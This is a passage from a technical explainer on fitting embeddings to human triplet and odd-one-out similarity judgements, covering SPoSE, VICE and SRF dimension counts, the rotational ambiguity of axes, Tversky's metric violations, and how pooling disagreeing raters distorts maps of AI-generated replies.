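For k = r = 10, the square root is 0.35, compared with 0.1 in the ordinary test, so the same gains give a t-value about 3.5 times smaller. Künstle and colleagues also use a stricter significance threshold because they test several dimensions.

In 81 simulations, this procedure found the true number of dimensions 73 per cent of the time, and every wrong estimate was too low. When noise was low, it was right in 25 of 27 cases, and both wrong estimates came from simulations with few items relative to the number of dimensions, such as 20 items in three dimensions. An estimate of three is therefore evidence that the rater uses at least three dimensions, and possibly more.

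With human data on colours, the procedure found two dimensions for each of three observers, which matches the colour circle. In another experiment, people compared pictures of a dotted surface tilted at eight different angles. Only the angle varied, but the procedure found one dimension for three observers, two dimensions for four observers and three dimensions for one observer. Künstle and colleagues suggest that people may have switched between cues such as the size and density of the dots. In a third experiment, the researchers distorted a landscape photograph using three settings, yet the judgements of two of the three observers seemed to need only two dimensions. The number of things a researcher varies is therefore a poor guide to the number of dimensions. This probably applies to prompts as well, since changing one instruction to an AI model can alter a reply's length, tone and vocabulary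 together.

The number of answers needed also depends on d, which is unknown before the answers are collected. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* reports a study of 30 wood samples in which the researchers expected three to five dimensions. The rule of thumb gave 900 to 1,500 questions, and they chose 1,218. If people had used ten dimensions, the same rule would have given about 2,900, and a test on 1,218 answers might well have underestimated the number of dimensions.

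### From 49 to 66 dimensions in THINGS

The number of dimensions in the model that Hebart and colleagues fitted to the THINGS judgements is determined during fitting. The model gives each photograph a weight of zero or more on every dimension, and a penalty shrinks weights towards zero if they contribute little. Dimensions with almost no weight left then drop out. The number of dimensions kept tends to grow with the dataset, because more answers can justify keeping a dimension that matters in only a few of them.

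The first 1.46 million judgements gave 49 dimensions. Hebart and colleagues fitted the model to subsets of those judgements and predicted that the number of dimensions would reach about 66.5 with 4.5 to 5 million judgements and level off at around 67.5. They then collected the larger dataset and obtained 66. The count varied between runs with different random starting points, and they kept the most reliable of 72 runs. The successful prediction is good evidence that the growth was regular and nearly over, at least for these photographs and this method, but not that people judge objects by 66 qualities. For instance, because weights can't be negative, opposites such as light and dark may take up two dimensions where a Euclidean map would need one.

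Many of the original 49 dimensions reappeared almost unchanged. Some new ones came from splitting a mixed dimension, such as one that had combined plants with the colour green. Others were narrower versions of old ones, such as dessert instead of food. Overall accuracy did not rise, so choosing the number of dimensions by accuracy might have given well under 66.

Such a test can easily miss a dimension that only distinguishes desserts from each other, because random questions rarely compare two desserts. A researcher who cares about differences within a small group, such as a few limericks among a thousand AI replies, needs to ask extra questions about that group and measure accuracy on those questions separately.

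## Whether the axes of an embedding can be read as concepts

"Concept space" can mean an arrangement of items in which distance represents dissimilarity, which ordinal embedding produces. It can also mean a set of named dimensions, such as "formal" or "animal-related", with a score for every item on each dimension. A researcher who wants to know which qualities people notice in AI outputs needs the named dimensions, but triplets determine at most the arrangement.

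Suppose a rater compares four replies only by formality and length, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The last two columns of the table give the same four points after the axes turn by 45 degrees. The first new coordinate is (formality + length)/√2 and the second is (length − formality)/√2.

| Reply | Formality | Length | First new axis | Second new axis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Casual text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
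| Formal note | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Casual ramble | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Formal letter | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 |

Rotating the embedding changes no distances, so the rater's answers and error rates fit both versions equally well. Someone who saw only the new axes might name them "effort" and "chattiness", which sound as plausible as "formality" and "length" do for the original axes.

### SPoSE and VICE

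To fix the axes, researchers have to assume something about what dimensions are like. The best-known method is *sparse positive similarity embedding* (SPoSE), which produced the 49 and 66 dimensions of the THINGS photographs. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, introduced it. Each object i has a list xᵢ of non-negative weights, which can represent how much of each quality the object has. The similarity of two objects is the inner product of their lists,

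Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ,

and a person who sees i, j and k picks k as the odd one out with probability

exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)).

This rule is called a *softmax*. The penalty that shrinks unneeded weights during fitting is an *L1 penalty*, which is proportional to the sum of all the weights. It makes the weights *sparse*, meaning that most are zero. In the 49-dimensional model, the median object has non-zero weights on 14 dimensions.

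Inner products and distances can give different similarities for the same coordinates. On the map of the four replies, the note is equally far from the casual text and the letter. If SPoSE uses the same coordinates as weights, the inner product is 4 for the note and the letter and 0 for the other two pairs, so the model picks the text as the odd one out 96 per cent of the time. The text and the note are both short, but their shared zero for length adds nothing to the inner product. SPoSE thus assumes that similarity comes only from features that both items have.

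An inner product can also make an item more similar to something else than to an exact copy of itself, which is impossible with a distance. If the letter's formality rose to 3, its inner product with the note would be 6, while the note's inner product with its own copy would still be 4. Zheng and colleagues also tried Euclidean distances and got similar but slightly worse results overall, so the choices themselves give only a weak reason to prefer inner products.

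*VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) kept the softmax and the non-negative weights but replaced the L1 penalty with a prior that many weights lie close to zero and the rest spread widely. It used this prior because the weights on the two most important SPoSE dimensions had that pattern. VICE estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, and keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have weights on it that are very probably above zero.

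### Which freedom each constraint removes

Under SPoSE's model, exact answer rates would determine every inner product between two different items, up to a constant that all of them share. The table lists the ways the weights could still change and what prevents each.

| Change to the weights | What rules it out |
| --- | --- |
| Shift all the points | The inner product, which depends on where zero is |
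| Stretch the whole map or one dimension | The softmax, because larger inner products change the answer rates |
| Add a dimension on which every item has the same weight | Only the penalty, because the answer rates stay the same |
| Rotate or reflect the points | Non-negativity, if the items are spread widely enough |
| List the dimensions in a different order | Nothing |

In the example of the four replies, non-negativity excludes the 45-degree rotation because the rotation would give the note a weight of −1.41. In a distance model, non-negativity would exclude nothing, because raising all the points by 1.41 would remove the negative weight without changing any distance, so the two assumptions fix the axes only together.

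Even then, the result depends on the replies. The note has formality but no length, and the ramble has length but no formality, so they lie on the two axes and any small rotation makes one of their weights negative. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, use the term *separability* for this condition, in which every dimension has some item with a positive weight on that dimension alone. Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami (2014), in *Non-Negative matrix factorization revisited*, proved that a weaker condition is sufficient. The items must spread out enough to surround a certain round cone that touches every face of the non-negative region, but they need not include such pure cases. Checking this weaker condition is NP-complete.

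The next example has no pure cases. A model writes many replies of three types, and each type has two of the qualities formal, long and funny. The rater judges similarity by counting the qualities two replies share.

| Type of reply | Formal, long, funny | After a rotation | One dimension per type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal and long | 1, 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 1.33 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Formal and funny | 1, 0, 1 | 0.33, 1.33, 0.33 | 0, 1, 0 |
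| Long and funny | 0, 1, 1 | 1.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1, 0, 0 |

In the first two versions, the inner product is 2 for replies of the same type and 1 for replies of different types. The rotation keeps all the weights non-negative, so non-negativity doesn't exclude it. *Low-Rank Dependence Decomposition via Accelerated Symmetric Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Ghita, Desai and colleagues, 2026) states that non-negativity removes the freedom to rotate, then adds a condition about spread, without which the claim doesn't hold.

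In the third version the inner products are 1 and 0. Adding the same constant to every pair's inner product doesn't change the softmax, so this version also predicts the same answers. Its weights add up to half as much, so the L1 penalty favours it. SPoSE would return three kinds of reply as its dimensions, although the rater was counting three qualities that different kinds share. Adding replies that are only formal, only long or only funny would rule out both alternatives. A researcher who controls the prompts can ask the model for such replies.

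The penalty also merges dimensions that often occur together. If the formal replies are nearly always the polite ones, one dimension can produce almost the same inner products as two, with 29 per cent less total weight. Zheng and colleagues point out that data may not separate such dimensions anyway. A missing dimension is therefore only weak evidence that people don't notice the quality.

A stronger constraint could guarantee unique dimensions, but the map would lose much of its detail. *Orthogonal symmetric non-negative matrix factorization under the stochastic block model* (2016) proves uniqueness, up to order, for a related model whose dimensions must also be at right angles to one another. Each item can then have a non-zero weight on only one dimension, so the map becomes a list of groups.

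It is hard to say whether the THINGS photographs are spread widely enough. Fu and colleagues report that random weights almost always meet the weaker condition if each of the d dimensions has at least d − 1 zeros. With 66 dimensions, that means 65 zeros among 1,854 objects, and a sparse model has far more. But the penalty produced some of those zeros, and real zeros follow patterns instead of falling at random. In the example of the three types, a third of the weights on each dimension are zero, however many replies there are, and the condition still fails.

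### Whether the same dimensions return

SPoSE and VICE both start from random weights and can stop at different local optima. Muttenthaler and colleagues ran each method 20 times on three sets of odd-one-out judgements. They counted a dimension as reproduced in another run if it correlated above 0.8 with its best match in that run.

| Items | SPoSE: dimensions | SPoSE: reproduced | VICE: dimensions | VICE: reproduced |
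| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,854 THINGS objects | 52 | 81% | 44 | 87% |
| 2,372 adjectives | 22 | 72% | 21 | 77% |
| 36 foods | 16 | 63% | 5 | 87% |

The most stable dimensions come from a study of materials. Schmidt, Hebart and colleagues (2025), in *Core dimensions of human material perception*, collected 1.87 million triplets about 600 photographs of 200 materials, such as brass, fleece and oil. SPoSE produced 36 dimensions, which predicted 71.9 per cent of new answers against a noise ceiling of 73.8 per cent. Over 50 random starts, 34 of the dimensions had a reproducibility above 0.8, and 28 were above 0.9. Removing a random 18 per cent of the materials, and with them about 45 per cent of the triplets, lowered reproducibility by only 0.07 on average. Removing metals and stones instead had a similar effect, though it changed the dimensions for metallic and golden materials slightly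 more.

Dimensions are less stable when the method changes. On the food dataset, VICE and SPoSE predicted new choices about equally well, at 69.3 and 69.8 per cent, but VICE used 5 dimensions and SPoSE used 16. The dataset includes every possible set of three foods, so a lack of questions can't explain the difference.

Similarity-based representation factorization (SRF), from 2026, first calculates how often people chose each pair of objects as the most similar when both were on the screen. It then looks for non-negative weights W such that WWᵀ is close to this table of choice rates. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* reports 35 dimensions for the larger THINGS dataset, compared with 66 for SPoSE. SRF predicted 63.97 per cent of new choices and SPoSE predicted 64.12 per cent. SRF's dimensions were stable across 30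 random starts, with a reliability above 0.82 on every dataset tested. But because SRF has only 35 dimensions, at most 35 of SPoSE's 66 can be matched to them one to one.

Part of the difference may come from how the two methods handle the baseline choice rate. People choose one of three pairs each time, so the average rate is about a third. SRF's dimensions have to reproduce this baseline, but a constant like this has no effect on the softmax in SPoSE.

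The number of dimensions VICE finds also depends on its settings. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* got between 4 and 14 dimensions for 30 wood samples, depending on the settings, and chose a model with nine. The paper concludes that the meaning of the dimensions was highly preserved across the best models, because their similarity tables had an average correlation of 0.92 with that of the chosen model. But rotating the axes doesn't change a similarity table, so the correlation shows that the arrangement of the samples was stable without showing whether the axes were.

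### Mental content or a product of the constraints

Some researchers read the dimensions as the contents of people's minds. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), which trains AI models to match SPoSE dimensions, calls the dimensions "interpretable as the latent structure of human cognition" and attributes this to their sparsity and non-negativity. The usual evidence is that the dimensions predict behaviour and recur across runs, and that people can name them.

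Successful predictions from an embedding are much stronger evidence for its arrangement of objects than for its axes. Zheng and colleagues used the 49 dimensions to predict several other kinds of data. The inner products correlated at 0.90 with similarities measured separately for 48 objects. Predicting an object's category from its nearest neighbour was correct in 85 per cent of cases, with 23 possible categories. The dimensions also predicted how typical an object is of its category and which features people had listed for it. All of these predictions use inner products, angles or a type of regression that gives the same result after any rotation, so randomly rotated axes would have predicted the data just as well.

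Reproducibility tests concern the axes, but any fixed rule for choosing axes should give similar results on the same answers. Tests are more informative when they change the items, as Schmidt and colleagues did, or add judgements, as Hebart and colleagues did. Many of Hebart and colleagues' 49 dimensions reappeared with the added judgements. However, both comparisons used SPoSE with the same constraints throughout. The results for foods and the comparison with SRF show how much can change when the constraints change.

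The names people give the dimensions are probably the best evidence of the three. Schmidt and colleagues showed 20 people images with high to low weights on each dimension and asked them to describe what varied. The answers included "mineral", "viscous" and "grainy". On average, the three most common labels for a dimension covered 81 per cent of the responses, though for one dimension they covered only 15 per cent. Schmidt and colleagues warn against treating the most common label as a perfect summary. Zheng and colleagues tried to predict each dimension from 5,929 features people had listed for objects, such as "made of metal". The median correlation was 0.58.

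People are good at finding a theme in a group of pictures. According to the work on SRF, surplus dimensions can look meaningful even when they only model noise. In the example of the three types of reply, the dimensions that SPoSE selects would be easy to name, would reappear in every run and would predict every answer rate exactly, but the rater did not use them. In a fairer test, people would name both the original and rotated axes without knowing which were which. If people named the original axes much more consistently, that would be evidence that the constraints had found something real.

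Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the interpretability of VICE's dimensions to constraints similar to SPoSE's. These constraints don't make the dimensions arbitrary, since in simulations SRF recovered the true dimensions well when each item had only a few of them, though it did worse when the dimensions were diffuse and overlapped. The constraints therefore seem reasonable for photographs of objects, since most objects are not animals and contain no metal. They seem less suitable for AI replies, because every reply has some length and some degree of formality, and it isn't clear what a formality of zero would be.

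For AI outputs, it may be safer not to read the axes at all. A researcher can ask people to rate some of the replies for formality and then find the direction on the map in which the ratings increase most. This direction rotates with the map, so it doesn't matter which axes the program returned. But such ratings cover only the qualities the researcher thought of. In the wood study, 45 people rated ten qualities, including glossiness and roughness, and the arrangement based on these ratings shared only about half its variance with the one based on similarity judgements. A later section discusses how differences between raters can also be used to fix the axes.

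## When one rater's judgements fit no single distance

A rater can answer every question carefully and still not be judging by distance. The fitting program does not detect this, because it finds the best placement it can for any set of answers. Distances must obey the axioms of a metric, and *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) questioned whether human similarity judgements obey any of them. Its evidence came mostly from ratings and recognition errors, and triplets test the axioms less directly.

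In any distance, every item is at distance zero from itself. Tversky questions this axiom by pointing out that people sometimes mistake an object for another one more often than they recognize it correctly. Triplets don't test the axiom, because a triplet question normally doesn't offer the anchor itself as a candidate.

### Asymmetric similarity

Symmetry means that A is as similar to B as B is to A. Tversky asked 69 students which of two sentences they preferred, and 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. He then had two groups of 77 students rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries. One group rated how similar the USSR is to Poland, for example, and the other how similar Poland is to the USSR. On average, students rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round.

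The effect also appears with simpler materials. Tversky and a colleague flashed two letters in succession to 32 people and asked whether the letters were the same. One letter was a standard that people knew in advance. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1 per cent of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4 per cent when the other letter contained the standard. *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli* describes an experiment in which ratings of colour patches became more asymmetric after people had seen some of the colours ten times as often as others.

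Tversky explained the asymmetry with the *contrast model*, which describes items by their features instead of by positions in a space. If A and B are the features of items a and b, and f measures how salient a set of features is, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θf(A and B) − αf(A only) − βf(B only).

Features that two items share raise their similarity, and features that only one of them has lower it. When people are asked how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so α, the weight on a's distinctive features, is larger than β, the weight on b's. A prominent item has more salient distinctive features, and these lower the similarity more when it comes first.

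Asymmetry of this kind would not affect triplets. If the salience of separate features adds up, the formula becomes

S(a, b) = (θ + α + β)f(A and B) − αf(A) − βf(B).

A triplet with anchor a compares S(a, b) with S(a, c), and the term αf(A) is the same in both. Replacing it with βf(A) changes no answer and makes the formula symmetric. A rater who followed the contrast model exactly would therefore give triplet answers that some symmetric dissimilarity also explains. So the asymmetric ratings are not, on their own, evidence against fitting a map to triplets, though they are evidence against using the map's distances to predict how people rate pairs.

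### The triangle inequality

In Tversky's best-known example against the triangle inequality, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia have little in common. The table gives invented dissimilarities for the three pairs.

| Pair | Dissimilarity | After adding 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jamaica–Cuba | 2 | 12 |
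| Cuba–Russia | 3 | 13 |
| Jamaica–Russia | 10 | 20 |

In the first column of numbers, the detour through Cuba is 5 units long, half the direct route, which violates the inequality. In the second, the detour is 25 and the direct route is 20, so the inequality holds. The pairs are in the same order in both columns, so every triplet comparison has the same result.

This works for any finite collection, because a large enough constant makes the sum of any two distances larger than any third distance. Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2025), in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, prove the same point by mapping all the distances between different items into the range from 1 to 2. Order data alone therefore can't refute the triangle inequality, as Tversky acknowledged. But as the constant grows, the items become almost equally far from one another, and n equally distant points need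 n − 1 dimensions. In ordinal embedding, a rater like the one in the example may simply seem to need many dimensions.

Testing the triangle inequality requires a further assumption. Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, added *segmental additivity*, which says that distances along a straight line add up. They studied items that varied in two attributes, including house plants, parallelograms and schematic faces, and measured dissimilarity in several ways, from similarity judgements to recognition errors. On every measure, items that differed in both attributes were more dissimilar than the triangle inequality and segmental additivity together allow, given how dissimilar items were when they differed in only one.

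Such a conflict could appear in triplets about four AI replies: one short and casual, one long and formal, one medium in both respects, and one short and formal. If the medium reply lies on the straight line between the first two, the route through it is the shortest possible, so the short formal reply can't be closer than the medium one to both of them. Yet in two triplets, a rater who cares about exact matches might judge the short formal reply closer to both, because it is exactly as short as the first and exactly as formal as the second.

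Tversky and Gati concluded that the two assumptions can't both hold for *separable* attributes, which people can attend to one at a time. Ordinal embedding can still fit the triplet answers by moving the medium reply off the line, but then a reply halfway between two others on the map may not be halfway between them in length or formality.

Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, made a different assumption, that similarity falls exponentially with distance. The triangle inequality then becomes

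Sim(A, B) × Sim(B, C) ≤ Sim(A, C).

Yearsley and colleagues recruited 431 people online to rate the similarity of pairs from sets such as razor, knife and fork on a scale from 1 to 9. After converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, they found violations of the constraint. Whether ratings violate it depends on how they are converted. Suppose two pairs get a 3 and the third gets a 1. If a 1 means no similarity at all, the converted ratings are 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which violate the constraint. If one divides the ratings by 9 instead, they become 1/3, 1/3 and 1/9, which satisfy it exactly. Yearsley and colleagues also note that the constraint is weaker if similarity falls off along a bell curve.

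Several psychologists have kept the idea of a space but changed the account of how people compare items in it. In Krumhansl's 1978 account, as Yearsley and colleagues describe it, people compare two items only on the dimensions they have in common. Russia and Cuba, for example, would be compared on politics. Nosofsky's model gives each dimension an adjustable attention weight. Yearsley and colleagues object that neither account predicts which dimensions people will use, so both can explain violations only after the fact. They prefer a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory, in which similarity depends on the overlap between subspaces. *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces* keeps the item vectors but compares them with a feature-based similarity function instead of a distance.

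### The three-item cycle test

If a rater switches dimensions from one question to the next, triplets can sometimes reveal it. Suppose a model writes three replies to the tenant with the broken boiler. X is a short, rude rhyme, Y is a short, polite message, and Z is a long, polite rhyme. When asked which of the other two is more like X, the rater thinks of length and picks Y. For Y, the rater thinks of manners and picks Z, and for Z, the rater thinks of form and picks X. The rater has judged each reply closer to the next one than to the previous one, so the answers form a cycle. As an earlier section explained, no map in any number of dimensions can satisfy such answers. The same argument rules out every other symmetric distance, even one that violates the triangle inequality.

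Victor and colleagues based a test on this cycle. They assume only that a rater picks the closer candidate more than half the time, so the test needs no link function. If the three majority answers for a set of three items contain no ties and don't form a cycle, some metric fits that set. Larger sets need further checks, because four items can form a cycle even when every set of three among them passes.

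A careful rater can produce a cycle by accident when the distances are nearly equal, so the researcher has to repeat the questions. For each set of three items, Victor and colleagues estimate the probability that the rater's true choice rates are free of cycles. Their symmetry index is the average logarithm of these probabilities. The index is 0 if cycles are certainly absent. With no data it is log(3/4), or −0.29, because two of the eight possible patterns of three answers are cycles.

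Most triplet collections can't be used for this test. A set of 100 replies has 485,100 possible triplet questions. If a researcher asks 4,000 of them at random, there is less than a one in ten chance that they include all three questions about even one set of three replies. The researcher therefore has to plan for the test, for example by choosing 100 sets of three and asking each question twice, which takes 600 answers. In simulations by Victor and colleagues, two repetitions gave the most information per answer about symmetry. Pooling answers from different raters can also create cycles, so the test should use one rater at a time.

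Odd-one-out judgements are even less suitable, because they can't produce a three-item cycle. In each judgement, the rater effectively picks the most similar pair. For the majority answers to form the cycle above, the rater would have to pick X–Y more often than X–Z, X–Z more often than Y–Z, and Y–Z more often than X–Y, which is impossible. The THINGS judgements would therefore pass the three-item test no matter how people had made them. Longer cycles can still appear, because they combine answers from different screens.

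### Trees instead of spaces

Judgements that pass the symmetry test may still fit a tree better than a space. *Extended similarity trees* (Corter and Tversky, 1986) describes the simplest kind of tree as a hierarchy of clusters. In such a tree, the distance between two items depends only on where their branches meet. If prose and verse are the two main branches, every limerick is the same distance from every business letter. These distances are *ultrametric*, meaning that for any three items, the two largest of the distances between them are equal.

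An *additive tree* is more flexible. Its branches can have any length, and the distance between two items is the length of the path between them. The plain reply and its ten variations, which did not fit in two dimensions, fit an additive tree with the plain reply in the middle and each variation at the end of its own branch. Items on a straight line also fit an additive tree.

Four triplet judgements about four items can rule out an additive tree. In such a tree, none of the sums d(a, b) + d(c, z), d(a, c) + d(b, z) and d(a, z) + d(b, c) can be larger than both of the others. Suppose z is farther from c than from a or b, and a and b are farther from each other than either is from c. Then the first sum is the largest, whatever the exact distances are, so no additive tree fits. The corners of a square have this pattern when a is opposite b and c is opposite z.

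Pruzansky and Tversky compared a program that fits additive trees with one that fits points in a plane. They applied both to about twenty sets of real data, and for most of the sets, one program gave a clearly better fit than the other.

Victor and colleagues have an index for each kind of tree. The ultrametric index is 0 without data, and positive values mean the answers are more hierarchical than unstructured answers would be. The additive-tree index is −0.41 without data and 0 for a perfect match. They applied all three indices to judgements of textures, faces and brightness.

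| | Textures | Faces | Brightness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items | 25 black-and-white patterns | 24 photographs of 12 people | 16 grey disks, each with a black or white surround |
| Raters | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Task | Rank 8 items by similarity to a ninth | Same as for textures | Odd one out |
| Symmetry index | Usually above −0.1 | Usually above −0.1 | Close to 0 |
| Ultrametric index | Typically −0.25 or lower | Below 0 overall, above 0 within each age group | Below 0 |
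| Additive-tree index | Above −0.41 | Around −0.41 | Above −0.17 |

A symmetry index of −0.1 means that a typical set of three has about a 90 per cent chance of having no cycle. For textures and faces, this is good evidence that a symmetric distance can describe a single rater's judgements, at least when items are taken three at a time. For brightness, however, the odd-one-out task guaranteed a good result.

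The tree indices varied more within each domain than the symmetry index did. Textures that formed a gently curving row on a fitted map were highly compatible with an additive tree. Those that formed a narrow V were less so, because the tips of the V are close together on the map, but in a tree the path between them goes back through the point of the V. The eight photographs within each age group showed some hierarchy, though the full set did not. Judgements of disks with the same surround fitted an additive tree well, as expected if people were judging a single quality. When the surrounds were mixed, one rater's judgements still fitted well, but another's fitted less well.

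These studies used simple visual materials and few raters, some of whom were also authors. Texts that differ in length, tone and form probably give a rater more chances to switch between qualities. The problem may also be confined to a few items. *Inducing Metric Violations in Human Similarity Judgements* describes how adding one carefully constructed stimulus made a similarity space non-Euclidean, although a Euclidean model had been adequate without it. If a map fits badly, it seems worth checking whether a few items account for most of the violations.

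### The other items on the screen

The distance between two items shouldn't depend on which other items are shown. Tversky tested whether similarity judgements follow this rule by asking people which of three candidates was most similar to a target, and changing only the third candidate. The target was a face with a neutral expression in one experiment and Austria in another.

| Target | First candidate | Second candidate | Third candidate |
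| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral face | Frowning: 44% | Smiling: 42% | Smiling: 14% |
| Neutral face | Frowning: 12% | Smiling: 80% | Frowning: 8% |
| Austria | Sweden: 49% | Hungary: 36% | Poland: 15% |
| Austria | Sweden: 14% | Hungary: 60% | Norway: 26% |

Tversky's explanation is that a feature matters more when it divides the items into groups. If two of the candidates smile, people tend to sort the faces by whether they smile, which puts the neutral face with the frowning one.

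A simpler explanation for some of these numbers is that Norway may have taken votes from Sweden because the two are similar. Suppose everyone has a fixed ranking of the countries by similarity to Austria. The 49 per cent who picked Sweden in the first group must rank it above Hungary, and the 60 per cent who picked Hungary in the second must rank it above Sweden. If the groups are alike, these shares can't add up to more than 100 per cent. They add up to 109, but with 35 people in each group the excess is only about three people. For the faces the same sum is 124 per cent, an excess of about 12 people in groups of 50. The faces are therefore much better evidence of a real context effect than the countries.

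Adding items to a collection can also change how similar the old ones seem. Tversky had people rate the similarity of neighbouring countries, using lists of only European pairs, only American pairs, or a mixture of the two. Average similarity was higher in the mixed lists, presumably because people notice that two countries are both European only when the list also includes countries that aren't.

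In a collection like THINGS, where each pair appears with several random third items, a map shows similarity averaged over those third items. The average therefore depends on what is in the collection. If a researcher adds a hundred limericks to a set of business letters, the letters may move closer together on the map even though nobody has changed their mind about how similar any two letters are.

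### The wording of the question

Even the questions "Which pair is more similar?" and "Which pair is more different?" can get the same answer. Tversky had one group of 30 people choose the more similar of two pairs of countries and another group choose the more different. Most people in both groups chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, 67 per cent as the more similar pair and 70 per cent as the more different. Tversky's explanation is that people attend more to common features when judging similarity and more to distinctive ones when judging difference, and well-known countries have many of both. Studies that ask for the odd one out could likewise get different results from studies that ask for the two most similar items, though both choices imply the same triplets.

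Researchers can also tell people what to compare. Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, showed students three objects at a time from a set of 190 THINGS objects. Depending on their group, students picked the two that looked most alike, the two that were most alike in concept and use, or the two they would most likely find together. A worked example for the last group showed a parrot, a chick and a tractor, and gave the chick and the tractor as the right answer because both could be found on a farm.

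Each instruction had one group that saw pictures and another that saw words, with 98 to 114 students per group after exclusions. For every pair of objects, Kim and colleagues calculated how often students chose it when both objects were on the screen. The results were similar for the picture and word versions of the same instruction, but clearly different across the three instructions. Each student followed only one instruction, so Kim and colleagues didn't observe anyone changing their answers. But the picture and word groups largely agreed despite being different people, so the instructions are a more likely cause of the differences than who was in each group. The estimates for single pairs are rough, because each pair appeared only about three to five times per task.

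Wang and colleagues went further, asking annotators to pick the odd one out of three AI-generated images on each of about ten aspects. "Can't tell" was also an option, and the researchers dropped an aspect from a set of images if at least three of the five annotators chose it. This left 257,391 combinations of images and aspects, each with its own votes. If the odd image changes with the aspect, no single distance can match all the answers. The researchers therefore trained a model that takes the aspect as an input and returns a different similarity for each one. A later section covers ways of fitting several distances at once.

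Wang and colleagues chose images that differ in several ways. They avoided random sets because in these one image is often the odd one out in every respect, or the images are too different to compare meaningfully. The aspect a rater chooses may therefore matter less in a varied collection of AI outputs than in a collection of replies to the same prompt, where the differences are small and the rater has to decide which of them counts.

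## What one embedding of disagreeing raters shows

A rater who switches between qualities can give answers that are inconsistent with any distance. A pool of raters can too, even if each rater sticks to one quality and never makes a mistake. Most large maps can have this problem because they pool answers from many raters and are fitted as if one person gave them all.

### Three groups with one quality each

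An AI model writes three replies that differ in length, formality and humour. A researcher scores each reply on each quality, using a scale where only the differences between scores matter.

| Reply | Length | Formality | Humour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| C | −2 | 0 | 1 |

A third of the raters judge similarity by length alone, a third by formality and a third by humour. For each group, the dissimilarity of two replies is the distance between them on a line, which is a valid metric.

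| Pair | Length group | Formality group | Humour group | All three qualities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A–B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.74 |
| A–C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3.74 |
| B–C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.74 |

The length and humour groups find A closer to B than to C. The formality and humour groups find B closer to C than to A. The length and formality groups find C closer to A than to B. Two thirds of the raters support each answer, but the three answers form a cycle that no symmetric distance can produce. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in the eighteenth century for elections, where voters rank candidates rather than pairs of replies.

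Fitting STE to the pooled answers places the three replies equally far apart. They are also equally far apart when all three qualities count, since each distance is then √(1 + 4 + 9). The map gives every answer a probability of 50 per cent, although 67 per cent of the raters give the majority answer to each question. A map with unequal distances can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so it predicts at most 56 per cent of the answers. A separate line for each group would predict all of them.

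Adding dimensions doesn't help, and neither would switching to any other model that gives each pair of replies a single score. STE has the same form as the *Bradley–Terry model* of preferences, in which the chance that a rater prefers one option to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. In STE the options are pairs of replies, and a pair's score is minus its squared distance. The model's log-odds are differences between scores, so they must add up to zero around a cycle, but the log-odds of the three majority answers add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.1. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar obstacle for preference models. It splits their approximation error into a part that a larger neural network can make as small as desired and a "triangle-curl" part, which is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

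Odd-one-out judgements would hide the cycle. The length group would pick C, the formality group B and the humour group A, so each reply would get a third of the votes, just as if everyone had guessed. Kim and colleagues deliberately created three such groups by telling students to judge objects by appearance, by concept or by context. Pooling those choices without recording the instructions would give one set of choice rates that described none of the groups.

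### How a link function reads disagreement

Among the boiler replies, A is a blunt two-line message, B is a polite two-line message and C is a polite full-page letter. Suppose half of the raters care only about length and the other half only about manners. When asked whether B is more like A or C, the length raters all pick A and the manners raters all pick C. With a logistic link, this 50:50 split places A and C equally far from B on the map, even though no rater finds them equally similar to B.

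If three quarters of the raters cared about length, the split would be 75:25 and the fitted squared distances would differ by ln 3, or 1.1. If nine tenths did, they would differ by ln 9, or 2.2. These differences depend on whom the researcher recruited, and would stay the same if every rater found the contrast between A and C twice as strong. As an earlier section explained, a single rater's mistakes can show how much two distances differ, but in a pool the same calculation may only reflect how many raters took each side.

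The pooled map can also fit perfectly. Suppose the four replies are short and blunt, short and polite, long and blunt, and long and polite. Half of the raters again judge by length and half by politeness, and they flip a coin when both candidates seem equally similar to the anchor. If each candidate shares a different quality with the anchor, the raters split evenly. If one candidate shares a quality and the other shares neither, 75 per cent pick the first. STE reproduces these rates exactly by placing the replies at the corners of a square with sides of about 1.05.

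Nobody in the pool weighs length and manners equally, although a reader would naturally conclude from this square that people do. A single rater who weighed them equally, and who made mistakes at the rate STE assumes, would give each answer as often as the pool does. Collecting more anonymous answers to these questions would therefore never show whether the raters disagree or each weigh the two equally.

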